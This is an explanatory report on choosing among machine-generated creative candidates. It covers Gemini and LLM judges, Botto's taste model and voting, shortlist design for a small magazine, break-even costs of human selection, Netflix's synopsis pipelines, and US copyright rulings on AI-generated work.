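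The artists also found that a complex starting form, which had led to great variety when people did the selecting, gave poor results with Gemini, so they had to start from a plain stack of spheres. This is not a fair comparison between human and automated selection, because people had been exploring freely while Gemini was selecting towards a target, a chicken. No artist worked towards the same target from the same starting form, so the project shows that Gemini can do the job but not how well it does compared with a person.

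Automation makes long runs affordable. A run cost about $24, including $16 for Gemini, which made 1,600 choices at about a cent each. But Gemini judged each form from a single fixed view, whereas a person using the system can turn it around and zoom in. In a side experiment, Gemini scored 25 forms at a time, and the artist could add to its choices or overrule them. The researchers found some of the results impressive, including a set of antlers, but they didn't compare this arrangement with either chooser working alone. Later versions of Gemini may be less sensitive to order.

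### Tests with real audiences

Field tests replace the raters with people reading the news or opening their email. The closest to a straight swap took place on the home page of a large German news site. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the page. In one, a human editor ordered all the articles. In the other, the editor's first three articles stayed in place, and an algorithm chose the fourth from the rest.

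Over more than 20 weeks, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks than the editor's. Its advantage depended on how much data it had about the reader. For people with 50 recorded visits, it got 18.5% more clicks, but when it had little personal data and relied on what other readers were clicking, the editor did better. The editor also did better on days with surprising news and during a week when a programming error cut the algorithm off from new personal data.

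The algorithm could give each reader a different article, while the editor had to choose one for everybody. A magazine that publishes one story a day must also choose for everybody, and the algorithm was worse at this without personal data. The comparison is old, however, and the algorithm predicted clicks from past behaviour without judging the writing. Claussen and colleagues also found that the algorithm narrowed the range of topics people read, which click counts don't show.

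*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested human experts on the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and measures which leads to more sales or sign-ups. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running such tests predicted the winners in 50 pairs of pages. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right, and their most confident predictions were no more accurate than the rest.

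These experts agreed with one another quite strongly, with an average κ of 0.53, but their shared ideas about what makes a good page didn't predict what visitors would do. They would probably have been good at choosing pages that other experts would like. Likewise, an editor who is excellent at judging what other editors admire might be poor at predicting what will sell.

The automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was only slightly better than chance on 330 tests, with a κ of 0.14 against the recorded winners. On the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, κ was 0.11, and the margin of error included zero. To filter out uncertain predictions, the system also collected 16 to 20 votes on each pair and gave a prediction only if at least 80% agreed, which happened in about half the tests. Among the significant tests that met this threshold, κ rose to 0.31. But a follow-up that required unanimous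 votes produced only 33 predictions, with a κ of −0.10, so the benefit of withholding uncertain predictions is unconfirmed.

These figures suggest that neither experts nor Gemini could reliably predict the winners from screenshots. They don't show that Gemini beats experts, because the experts judged a special set of 50 pairs and Dooskin compares their result with Gemini's on other sets. The company behind the work sells the automated judge, though it also reports results that count against its product.

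A publisher with a large enough audience can let its recipients make the final choice, instead of a person or a model. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. People wrote ten of the versions, and a language model wrote the other 40 with guidance from a predictive model trained on the advertiser's past tests. People reviewed the versions before the launch. The system first sent every version equally often, then sent more of those that recipients were opening.

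The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human-written one, though the AI had the advantage of 40 attempts against the humans' ten. In two smaller campaigns, the AI's lead was similar, at 46.7% and 36.2%. The predictive model would have made a very poor final choice. The version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and it ranked the actual winner only 19th.

Lee and colleagues argue that the model was still useful for shortlisting, because its top 30 included five of the six versions that beat the best human-written one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 30 versions picked at random from the 50 would include 3.6 of those six on average, and at least five of them 22% of the time. The model had already helped to choose which AI versions entered the test, so it may have had little left to distinguish. Either way, the result gives little reason to trust the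 model's ranking of the finalists.

A small magazine could copy part of this method. In simulations based on the email results, about 10,000 messages were usually enough to find a version better than the best human-written one, though more would be needed if the versions were closer in appeal. The method measures whether people open an email, which depends mostly on the few words they see first. To test whole stories, the magazine would need readers to finish and rate them, and it would have to send out the weaker stories too.

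None of these field tests had a person and a language model each pick one piece from the same small shortlist for the same audience, and there seems to be no such test in music or fiction either. Publishers' archives would make one fairly cheap to run. *LOLA* (2024), a study of online headlines, uses 17,618 tests with an average of about four headlines each to measure how often language models pick the headline with the highest click rate. Editors who had never seen the results could pick from the same sets, which would show whether they find that headline more often than the models do.

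## Drawing up the shortlist and presenting it to the chooser

Botto, an art project that has auctioned machine-made images since October 2021, works much like the magazine but on a far larger scale. Programs make the images, another program discards nearly all of them, and an online community picks a winner from the rest. The project publishes many of its rules and the proposals to change them, which makes it a good case for studying how a filter limits what people can choose afterwards.

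### From 70,000 images to one

The artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto. According to Botto's documentation, a program writes prompts from random words and phrases, and several image generators turn them into as many as 70,000 images a week. A "taste model", a reward model trained on the community's past votes, then selects 350. These join about 700 images left from earlier weeks in a voting pool of 1,050. At the end of the week, the winner goes to auction and the 349 images with the fewest voting points leave the pool. The rest stay and can win in a later week.

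Botto's manual page *Voting Points (VP)* says that members see two images at a time and pick one, or skip the pair if they dislike both. An image's score is the share of its appearances in which voters picked it. The site shows a high-scoring image 80% of the time and a low-scoring one 20% of the time. Every image has the top score until it has had ten views, so losing an early vote doesn't make it appear less often. An older Botto page describes a separate stage on the last day, when the site displays the 15 leading images in random order, without ranks, and members may campaign for their favourites. The community added this stage to separate the votes that train the model from the decision about what to release.

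*Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) describes how, in recent 13-week periods, the taste model has picked the last work alone, without a vote. It chooses the image with the strongest overall relationship to the twelve already released. The model searches everything Botto has ever made, which was more than three million images at the time of Botto's *Interstice*, a review of one such period. This rule favors resemblance, so an excellent image unlike any of the twelve would probably lose to an ordinary one that resembled them all.

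### What the voters never see

In a normal week, voters can reject any image the taste model proposes, but they can't ask for one it discarded. By January 2025, Botto had made over four million images that no voter had seen. The taste model has also become much more selective. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022) described a system that made 4,000 images a week and showed voters about one in 11. Botto now makes 70,000 a week and shows them one in 200.

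How often the filter removes the image voters would have liked best depends on the taste model's accuracy. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the voters' taste and both are normally distributed. That image would then reach the voters in about 70% of weeks with a pool of 4,000 images, but in only about 31% with a pool of 70,000. The larger pool still improves the shortlist, because the 350 images voters see are on average 1.45σ better than a random image, compared with 0.91σ with the smaller pool.

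A more lasting problem is that the taste model learns only from votes on images it let through. If it wrongly gives pencil drawings low scores, voters see few of them, and there are few votes to correct the mistake. Botto's makers therefore have the system include some images that differ from what it has shown before. They also start each new image generator with 15% of the voting pool and adjust that share as votes come in.

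One enthusiastic voter could distort the training too. Botto's documentation says that 500 votes from separate people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. The weekly vote for the winner has no such protection. Anyone who logs in gets 100 voting points a week, but members who deposit the project's tokens get one point for each token, and they can put them all on one image. *BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026), a May 2026 proposal put to a vote of Botto's members, would have limited each account to 100,000 points per image, to stop a single voter from deciding the result at the last minute. It failed, with 62.2% against. Votes on proposals are also weighted by tokens, so the people whose influence it would have reduced had a large say in the outcome.

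It isn't clear whether these precautions keep Botto's work varied. *In Search of Aesthetic Consensus* (Estorick, 2026) reports that, over the 52 images released in the first year, the range of colours narrowed and human figures became less common. The essay doesn't compare the winners with the images that voters or the taste model turned down, so the change could have come from the taste model, the voters or the image generators. The magazine can avoid this uncertainty by keeping every candidate and recording which step removed it.

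Botto's members have also approved a test close to the missing experiment in which a person and a program choose from the same shortlist. For one period under *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026), the system picks its own favourite from each week's 20 leading images and publishes its reasons, while the voters' winner goes to auction as usual. But the voters' ranking determines which 20 images the system sees, and members know which pick is the system's when they discuss the two. The evidence would be much better if outsiders compared the picks without knowing which was which.

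### Cutting a hundred stories to five

The magazine's filter should automatically reject stories only for faults that a program can recognise without any taste, such as running to 190 words when the page holds 150. A story that breaks off mid-sentence is usually faulty too, but a writer may end that way deliberately. One way to find rules that reject good stories is to run every rule on stories the editor has already published. Any rule that would have rejected one of them should mark stories for a second look instead of removing them.

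The next step is to remove near-duplicates, before the judge's ranking decides the shortlist. Otherwise, if the judge ranks stories about lighthouse keepers highly, five versions of the same story can take all five places. A program can group stories with very similar meanings, using the same method as the comparison of product ideas. Only the highest-ranked story in each group goes forward. To set the similarity threshold, the editor can read perhaps 50 pairs and mark those in which the second story was not worth reading. Two stories with the same plot may still be written very differently, so it is better to keep both in doubtful cases.

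The judge then fills four of the five places with its highest-ranked stories. A program fills the fifth by drawing at random from all the stories the judge ranked lower. The random place protects against the judge's mistakes and reduces the gain only slightly, from 1.80σ to about 1.75σ in the earlier calculation with a filter and an editor. In that calculation, the editor picks the random story on about 6% of mornings. If one candidate in ten is nonsense that the judge badly overrates, a shortlist filled entirely by the judge is nearly always all nonsense. With the random place, the editor gets at least one ordinary story about 94% of the time.

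Choosing the fifth story for being unlike the other four, which is closer to Botto's method, would probably add more variety than a random draw. But a random draw also measures what the filter is losing.

### Auditing the rejects

Suppose that 64 stories pass the simple checks each night and none are near-duplicates. The top four go on the shortlist, and a fifth place is reserved for a random draw from the other 60. Over 60 nights, the editor sees 60 of the 3,600 low-ranked stories without having to read a longer shortlist. Before choosing the day's story, the editor marks each of the five as fit to print or not, without knowing which one was drawn at random.

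In this invented example, the editor finds three of the 60 random stories fit to print.

$$\text{good stories ranked too low} \approx \frac{3}{60}\times 3{,}600 = 180$$

That is about three a night. Because the estimate is based on only three stories, the 95% interval for the share is wide, from about 1.7% to 13.7%, or about 60 to 490 stories.

Now suppose the editor also marks 96 of the 240 top-ranked stories, or 40%, as fit to print. A story from the top four is then eight times as likely to be good as one from below, so the judge's ranking is clearly useful. But the judge passed only 96 of an estimated 276 good stories, or 35%. Even a perfect filter could have passed only 240, so some of this loss is unavoidable, and a low figure isn't necessarily a reason to replace the judge.

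The magazine needs only one story a day, so it matters more whether any rejects were better than the published story. Readers can test this by comparing each published story with a random reject from the same night, without being told which is which. Some rejects will win under any realistic filter. In the earlier example, with a filter accuracy of 0.5 and an editor accuracy of 0.8, a random reject would actually be better than the published story about 7% of the time. Readers' mistakes raise the measured figure, so several people should judge each pair. If rejects still win a quarter of the time, the filter or the editor needs attention.

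The stories that fail the simple checks, 36 a night or 2,160 in 60 nights, need their own sample because they failed for different reasons. If the editor reads 60 of them and finds none worth printing, that is reassuring, but up to 5% of the 2,160, or about 108 stories, could still be good. When the editor finds a good one, the record of which rule removed it shows what to fix.

### Whether people drift to the middle of a set

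The choice may depend on which other stories are on the shortlist. Chen and Jiao tested this with posters. They showed 50 people, 60% of whom had some design training, 16 sets of eight posters and asked which one they liked most in each set. The posters in each theme ran along a scale from −3 (sparsest) to +3 (busiest), with two similar designs at the centre. Varied sets covered the whole scale, while low-variance sets ran only from −1 to +1.

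| Question | Centre chosen in varied sets | Centre chosen in similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Which do you like most? | 56% | 34% |
| Which best represents the set? | 66% | 38% |

Two of the eight posters counted as central, so random choice would pick a central one 25% of the time. Chen and Jiao explain the result by ensemble perception, the ability to take in the average of a group of objects at a glance, with the average then pulling people's preferences towards it. People gave much the same reasons for choosing central posters as for others, mostly that they were more attractive or creative, so they may not have noticed any pull. This effect would depend on which other posters were in view, unlike typicality bias, which favours what is familiar from elsewhere.

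The difference between the varied and similar sets is hard to interpret because the similar sets repeated the central design. Four of the eight posters in each similar set were at the centre, but the count included only two of them. If all four were equally popular, people chose a central poster in 68% of the similar sets, compared with 50% expected by chance. The preference for the centre would still be stronger relative to chance in the varied sets, but the gap between 56% for varied sets and 34% for similar sets exaggerates the difference.

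Even the 56% may have little to do with averages. Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, and the ends of the scale were very bare or very crowded, so many people may have thought the moderate designs were better. Separate ratings of each poster would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Chen and Jiao didn't collect any. They also mention the compromise effect, a known tendency to choose an intermediate option over the extremes, which would produce the same result without any visual averaging.

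A magazine that suspects such an effect can test it by showing the same story alongside different ones. Half of a group of readers see a strange story with four plain ones, and the other half see it with two plain ones and two that are even stranger but about equally well liked. If that story wins more often in the second group, the other stories are affecting the choice. This matters for the reserved place, because a random story is often the odd one out and could lose for that reason alone.

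### Too many options, or too little difference

In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2025) followed students with little or no experience of music production through a ten-week course in which teams made three songs with AI tools. The researchers interviewed nine of the 20 students. Many felt overwhelmed by the number of melodies, beats and lyrics the tools produced, and they relied mainly on gut feeling to choose. One team generated about 50 melodies with the music program Suno before picking one. In another, each member brought ten to twenty versions to a meeting. One student liked the fifth version of a beat so much that the team never listened to the sixth or seventh.

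Stopping early can be reasonable. If the fifth beat was better than 95% of what the tool could make, there was only about a 10% chance that either of the next two would be better. But the chooser has to recognise such a beat, and these students weren't always confident that they could. One recalled that every idea seemed good at first, so the team combined them until the song had too many tracks. These are nine people's recollections, and nobody measured whether the songs would have been better if the students had listened longer.

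Botto's experienced voters have a similar difficulty. *BIP-98*, a proposal from May 2026, would cut the voting pool from more than 1,000 images to 512 because most voters look at only a small fraction of it. Showing every image ten times takes at least 5,250 two-way comparisons for a pool of 1,050 and at least 2,560 for a pool of 512. *BIP-98* acknowledges that voters would see less of what Botto makes and that the taste model might learn more slowly. With about five hours of voting on the proposal left, 71.9% of the votes were in favour, according to MannyBotto's summary of *BIP-98* (2026).

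A shortlist can also be so uniform that skill makes no difference. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) compared 50 professional visual artists, who averaged 22 years of work, with 49 laypeople matched for education and first language. They all wrote short prompts for an image generator, either to copy a reference picture or to make something as different from it as possible. The generator returned four images, and participants had 30 seconds to pick the one that best suited the task.

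The artists' prompts led to somewhat closer copies and somewhat more different new images. The artists were no better than the laypeople at picking one of the four images (p = 0.71), but the four were nearly the same. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, whereas the images that one artist made from different reference pictures averaged 0.63. With images this similar, the results might not have shown an advantage even if the artists were excellent at choosing.

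The standard of success was also narrow. Eisenmann and colleagues used CLIP, a program that represents images as numbers, to decide which of the four was closest to the reference picture or furthest from it. An artist who chose a copy because it captured the light of the original might have chosen well and still scored badly. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether an artist would be better than a layperson at choosing the most beautiful of five quite different pictures, but it is a good reason to remove near-duplicates before asking anyone to choose.

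### Running the session

Five stories of 150 words take about three minutes to read, so the magazine could easily show the editor more. In the earlier calculation, where the judge fills every place, a shortlist of three gives a total gain of 1.67σ, five gives 1.80σ, ten gives 1.91σ and twenty gives 1.98σ. Going from five to ten doubles the reading for an extra 0.11σ, and assumes the editor reads the tenth story as carefully as the first. If the longer list reduces the editor's accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.72, the extra gain disappears. For longer work, such as songs or 3,000-word stories, three or four candidates may be the most a busy person will judge properly.

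Chen and Jiao suggest showing small groups of options one after another so that people are less influenced by the whole set, but they didn't test this. With stories, the editor can read each one on its own page and give it a quick rating before seeing them all together. The ratings record a first impression of each story, and the final side-by-side view makes it easier to compare two close favourites. Pictures are quicker to compare in pairs, as on Botto's site. A knockout among five pictures takes four comparisons, but one mistaken choice can eliminate a good picture early.

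The page shouldn't show who or what made each candidate, since a label can change how the chooser judges the same text. If all the stories come from one model, the main things to hide are the prompt and whether a story came from the reserved place. For the same reason, Botto doesn't mark which images in its pool are remixes of older ones. Hiding authorship matters more when people's work competes with a machine's. In a study by Fu and colleagues, students found it easy to reject an AI's ideas but hesitated to criticise a teammate's.

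The automated judge's scores should stay hidden until the editor has chosen. An editor who sees that story two scored 9.1 may look for its strengths, and then repeat the judge's mistakes instead of catching them. The score contains some information, but a program can combine it with the editor's ratings afterwards if a test shows that this improves the choice. Keeping the judge's scores separate from the editor's choice also gives the magazine a daily record of how often the two agree.

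The pipeline should show the stories in a new random order every morning and record each story's position. If position doesn't affect the choice, the editor should pick from each of the five positions about 20 times over 100 mornings. If the editor picks the first story 35 times, that is very unlikely to be luck. The editor may be clicking on the first acceptable story, in which case a shorter list would probably help more than a reminder to read everything.

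A magazine can also use extra reading time by adding a second editor. If both editors have an accuracy of 0.8 and make unrelated errors, averaging their ratings of five stories gives a total of 1.89σ, about the same as one editor reading ten. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total is 1.84σ. These figures apply only when the magazine is trying to predict its readers' taste. If it exists to express one editor's taste, averaging in another editor's ratings can only dilute that taste.

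Groups can find it hard to criticise members' work and to reach a decision. One of Fu and colleagues' students said that nobody wanted to say bad things about a teammate's work, another said that the discussions would have been endless without a time limit, and several wanted one decisive person to settle the matter. A sensible arrangement is for each person to rate the stories alone before any discussion, and for one named editor to make the final decision by a fixed time. Private ratings stop the first speaker from influencing how the others rate the stories, which is harder to prevent when members can campaign openly for their favourites, as Botto allows.

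Finally, the page needs a "none of these" button. In the audit example, 40% of top-ranked stories and 5% of random ones were fit to print. If the five stories succeed or fail independently, none will be fit to print on about one morning in eight. Botto's voters can skip a pair they dislike, but they can't reject the whole week's pieces, so one goes to auction even if they dislike them all.

The editor will rarely use the button if it leaves an empty page at nine o'clock, so the magazine has to decide in advance what happens next. It could show the next five stories, or publish a good runner-up from an earlier morning, much as Botto lets losing images stay in the pool. But runners-up need a fair comparison with new stories. Botto's *BIP-17*, a proposal to remove images according to their total points over a whole period, warned that newer images would be less likely to survive because older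 ones have had more time to collect points. An editor choosing between last week's runner-up and today's best story should see both without dates or past ratings.

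## Deciding when to keep the human choice and when to automate it

Even a well-run session takes a person's time, and the piece can't be published until that person has chosen. The time and delay are minor for a magazine that publishes one story a day but significant for a publisher that runs the same pipeline for dozens of newsletters, covers and web pages, because delays grow much faster than the number of pieces.

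### What waiting costs

Suppose an editor can clear 12 shortlists in a working day and the pipelines deliver 15. The backlog grows by three a day, so after four working weeks 60 shortlists are waiting, which is five days' work.

A queue also forms when the editor is fast enough on average, because shortlists sometimes arrive together or behind one that takes a long time. Let c be the number of shortlists the editor can clear in a day and a the number that arrive. In the standard model, which assumes random arrivals and random (exponentially distributed) choosing times, the average number in the queue, including the one on the editor's screen, is a/(c − a). A new shortlist has to wait for all of those and then take its own turn. Each turn lasts 1/c of a day on average, so its average time in the system is

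$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{a}{c-a}+1\right)=\frac{1}{c-a}$$

The wait is half a day with 10 arrivals a day and two days with 11.5, so 15% more work makes the wait four times as long.

More regular work shortens the wait. If every choice took the same time, the average wait at 11.5 arrivals would fall to about one day. The magazine's single shortlist arrives at eight every morning and never waits in a queue.

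The publisher with 15 shortlists a day has several remedies.

| Remedy | Average time in the system | What the publisher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pipelines 10 times a day | 0.5 days | Five pieces a day |
| Cut shortlists from five pieces to three | 0.2 days | About 0.13σ of quality per piece |
| Have two editors share the queue | 0.14 days | A second salary and a single taste |
| Set a deadline, after which the judge's pick goes out | At most the deadline | A human choice for at least one piece in five |

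The second row assumes that choosing time is proportional to the number of pieces, so the editor can clear 20 of the shorter lists.

Shorter shortlists and a deadline lower quality by about the same amount. In the earlier example, an editor choosing from five stories improves on the judge's first pick by 0.55σ. Twelve such choices a day add 6.6σ in total, while 15 choices from shortlists of three add 6.3σ. But a deadline leaves to chance which pieces the editor misses, so if some have to go out without a human choice, the publisher should decide which ones.

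### A break-even rule

A human choice is worth its cost when

$$v\,\Delta > w\,t + k\,d$$

Here Δ is the quality that the editor adds, in units of σ, and v is the value of one σ for that piece. The editor spends time t at wage w, and the choice delays the piece by d days at a cost of k per day. Δ should be measured against the automated judge's pick, because the publisher could have that for almost nothing. Comparing the editor's pick with a random candidate would make the editor look far more useful.

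For the daily story, if the magazine has 2,000 readers and one σ of quality is worth a cent to each, the editor's 0.55σ is worth $11. Five minutes of reading and choosing at $36 an hour costs $3 and doesn't delay the issue, which isn't due until nine. The editor is worth keeping, and would be for any magazine with more than about 545 readers. An editor no more accurate than the filter, whose errors were unrelated to the filter's, would add only 0.23σ and need about 1,300 readers to break even.

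Suppose a shop needs 5,000 product descriptions, and the average page gets 40 visitors who value quality at the same rate. Having a person choose each description adds 22 cents of value per page, but takes two minutes and costs $1.20. The whole job would take one person about four weeks, and the shop would pay $6,000 for $1,100 worth of improvement. It would also lose sales while products had no description.

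But some pages get many more visitors than the average. A human choice breaks even at about 220 visitors, and if 300 of the pages get more than that, the editor can choose for those pages in ten hours. The shop can also avoid the delay by publishing the judge's pick at once and replacing it later. That works better for a description of a kettle than for a story, because people read a story once.

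The value of one σ is the hardest number to find, and the cent per reader is an invented figure. A publisher who can't estimate the value can calculate the break-even point instead. For the magazine with 2,000 readers, the editor is worth the cost if a candidate better than 84% of the others is worth over about a quarter of a cent more per reader than an average one.

The rule also leaves out rare but serious errors. One description that wrongly calls a toy safe for babies may do more harm than a thousand dull ones. But an approver can be responsible for catching such errors, and a person can approve one piece much faster than choose among five.

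### Two pipelines at Netflix

Netflix keeps people in one of its text pipelines and has automated release in another, which roughly fits the break-even rule.

Netflix keeps writers and editors in its pipeline for synopses, the short descriptions that members read when deciding what to watch. ZenML's *Automated Synopsis Generation Pipeline with Human-in-the-Loop Quality Control* (2025), which summarizes a talk by a Netflix engineer, describes how a language model condenses scripts and captions into a summary and then drafts synopses from it. Five LLM judges check each draft for plot content, factual accuracy, tone, clarity and writing style, and writers see only the drafts that pass every check. Writers working on shows about three months from launch can then adopt, edit or reject the drafts, and editors check the result. The engineer said that the drafts save substantial time and that Netflix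 has hired more writers, who now produce more synopses per title.

In a Netflix TechBlog post (2026), Gabriela Alessio, Cameron Taylor and Cameron R. Wolfe describe the company's work on such judges. Three writers scored about 1,000 synopses and at first often disagreed. Netflix replaced a four-point scale with pass or fail, let writers consult past examples and kept a searchable list of common errors. After eight rounds of about 50 synopses each, agreement reached roughly 80%. The team then built a test set of about 600 synopses and tuned a separate judge for each criterion, since a single prompt covering all of them did badly. The finished system agreed with the writers more than 85% of the time.

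The 85% figure doesn't show that the judges are better than the writers. It measures agreement with a consensus label, which is easier to match than one colleague's opinion, and a language model helped combine the writers' scores into that label. The judges also decide only whether a synopsis passes. A judge can do that very well and still be no help in choosing between two synopses that both pass, so the figure is no evidence for automating a final choice.

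The other pipeline writes one-sentence explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which it produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. LLM judges check every one. If an explanation fails, the model gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, before the system drops it. More than 75% pass. The pipeline costs a few thousand dollars a week to run, or around a cent per explanation. If people checked 200,000 explanations a week instead, at one minute each, Netflix would need more than 80 full-time readers.

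In a five-week test on tens of millions of members, members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions led to watching something. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the test can't show whether people would have approved better explanations, or whether the judges helped.

### Learning one editor's taste

An editor who chooses every morning is also producing data, and a program might eventually learn to predict the choices. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily from two stories to five. If the model gives story i a score of $s_i$, the predicted probability that the editor picks it is

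$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(s_j)}$$

If one story scores 1 and the other four score 0, the model predicts that the editor will pick it about 40% of the time. Training adjusts the model to make the editor's actual picks more probable.

The magazine therefore has to keep all five stories every day. An archive of winners can't show what the editor turned down, and a story that beat four dull ones may be ordinary. The magazine should also store the order on the page, the judge's hidden scores, which story came from the random place, any use of the "none of these" button, and the versions of the writing model and the prompt. Netflix records every edit writers make to a draft, as well as the drafts they reject.

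Writing a sentence on why the winner won takes a few seconds and is worth doing. Kong and colleagues tuned their judges' rubrics with wrong verdicts alone, and separately with wrong verdicts plus cases where the judge rejected an explanation for a different reason than people did. On two of the three criteria, using the reasons made the judge better at catching bad explanations, although on one of those two it also rejected more good ones. On the third, the original rubric already had little room to improve. These criteria are closer to rules than to taste, so the benefit for fiction may be smaller.

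Choosing one story from five gives four comparisons. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance, and the magazine would need 500 mornings to collect that many. Until then, the records are more useful for testing an LLM judge or improving its rubric than for training a reward model.

In *Artificial-Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Leon Hudson describes an experiment to predict his decisions as editor of Mythaxis, a small online magazine of speculative fiction. He had accepted 99 stories and rejected about twenty times as many. A colleague used text-analysis software to measure features such as pronouns, punctuation, tone and topics in three groups of stories: acceptances, rejections, and rejections that had made the shortlist. For about a year, the tools predicted the outcome for each new submission, while Hudson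 read everything and decided independently.

The tools sometimes marked half the submissions as acceptances, about a hundred stories for an issue with room for seven, and they rejected most of the stories Hudson chose. Flipping a coin for each submission would also have marked about half of them as acceptances, but it would have included about half of Hudson's choices.

Hudson blames the small, varied dataset, in which stories ran from 1,000 to over 7,000 words and came in many subgenres and several regional spellings. The features were probably a problem too. Counting pronouns can't show whether an ending works, and Hudson deliberately avoided language models, which at least process the whole text. An editor's taste may still be predictable, but the failure shows how little a program can learn about it from 99 acceptances and surface features alone, and why it's worth running such a tool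 in the background before trusting it.

More data wouldn't remove the bias that the filter introduces. Suppose an editor cares only about plot, and a filter shortlists any story with either lyrical prose or a strong plot. Half of all candidates are lyrical, half have strong plots, and the two traits are unrelated. Every plain story on the shortlist has a strong plot, because it could not have passed the filter otherwise, but only half the lyrical ones do. A plain story on the shortlist is therefore more likely to be picked than a lyrical one. Unless the model can recognise a strong plot directly, it will learn that the editor dislikes lyrical prose, and if it then ranks all hundred candidates, it will mark down good lyrical stories.

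The random fifth place helps because those stories didn't have to pass the filter. A better source is a separate set of, say, ten random pairs a week from the whole pool. The magazine should keep collecting these pairs after the model starts choosing the shortlist, or the model will learn mostly from its own selections, as Botto's taste model does.

### Responsibility and ownership

Some reasons for a human choice would remain even if a program chose just as well. For example, someone has to answer for a story that libels a neighbour or copies another writer. That justifies having a person read the story before it is published, but not having them choose it from five candidates. A mandatory sign-off doesn't ensure even that reading, since an editor can approve a story without opening it. A publisher that automates the choice also remains answerable, because it set up the pipeline and put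 its name on the result.

An editor who stops choosing what goes in a magazine will probably also care about it less, though this is hard to measure. At a small magazine, reading may be much of the point of the job. Hudson wanted a tool to sort submissions because reading them all takes so long, yet concludes that there is "no substitute for humans reading them". For such an editor, some of the reading time in the break-even rule should count as a benefit. Larger companies can have similar commitments. The Netflix engineer presented keeping writers as a principle as well as a way to maintain quality.

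Readers may also care who chose the piece. Labels change how people judge a text, and a magazine that advertises stories "chosen by our editor" would break that promise by automating the choice, even if the automated judge chose better stories.

### Copyright

In the United States, choosing one finished story from five probably gives the editor no copyright in it. In the main official statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make a user the author of what current systems produce, because the system determines most of the expression. The Office then considered "authorship by adoption", the idea that a person becomes the author by accepting a result as their own.

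The U.S. Copyright Office agreed with critics, quoting one of them, that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". Trying hundreds of prompts doesn't change this, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. The law professor Daniel Gervais gave the example of a customer who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery, which doesn't make the customer its author. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel. One group of publishers had supported treating it as authorship, comparing it to a painter dabbing at a canvas until the picture looks right.

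A person can get copyright protection by doing more than choosing the final piece. If the editor rewrites part of a story creatively enough, copyright covers the rewritten part. It can also cover a creative selection and arrangement of several pieces, as it did for a comic book that combined a person's text with AI-generated images. The Copyright Office generally considers two or three elements too few for this kind of protection. An anthology of thirty creatively chosen and ordered stories might qualify, but the protection would not stop anyone from reprinting a single machine-written story.

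Court rulings since then haven't settled the legal position of a person who chooses the final piece. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the applicant had named an AI system as the only author of a picture. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register it because a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Faegre Drinker, 2026, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*). Because the application named no human author, the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office has drawn a clear line.

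*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to the editor's situation. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize with it at the 2022 Colorado State Fair and sued when the Copyright Office refused to register it. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, the Office maintains that AI output doesn't qualify for registration, even when a person has refined or curated it, unless the applicant claims only their own contributions. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* appeared.

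Other countries may give selection more weight. According to the Copyright Office's survey of foreign law, Japan's 2024 guidelines count the user's selection from multiple outputs as a relevant factor. In 2023 a Beijing court protected an image whose maker had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. At the time of the survey, British law protected computer-generated works with no human author and gave the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements, so it might not matter there who chose the final piece.

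For an American magazine, copyright is a reason to have the editor rewrite the piece or supply some of the text that goes in, but it gives little reason to have the editor choose the final piece.

### Handing over in stages

If automation looks better on the numbers, the publisher with 15 shortlists a day can first test the judge without publishing its picks. The judge and the editor each choose from every shortlist, the editor without seeing the judge's pick, and the publisher uses only the editor's choice. Suppose they pick the same piece on 46 of 100 shortlists, when guessing would give 20. Readers then compare the two picks on the other 54, without labels. If they prefer the editor's pick 32 times, that is 59% with a margin of error of 13 points, so the editor's advantage could be large or nonexistent. Four times as many shortlists would halve the margin. At 15 a day, the extra 300 would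 take four more working weeks, if the editor could keep up. Using past shortlists is quicker if the archive is complete.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends a related check for companies that already run A/B tests. They can run the judge on the tested versions afterwards and see whether the version it preferred did better with users. This takes little extra work because the users have already made their choices.

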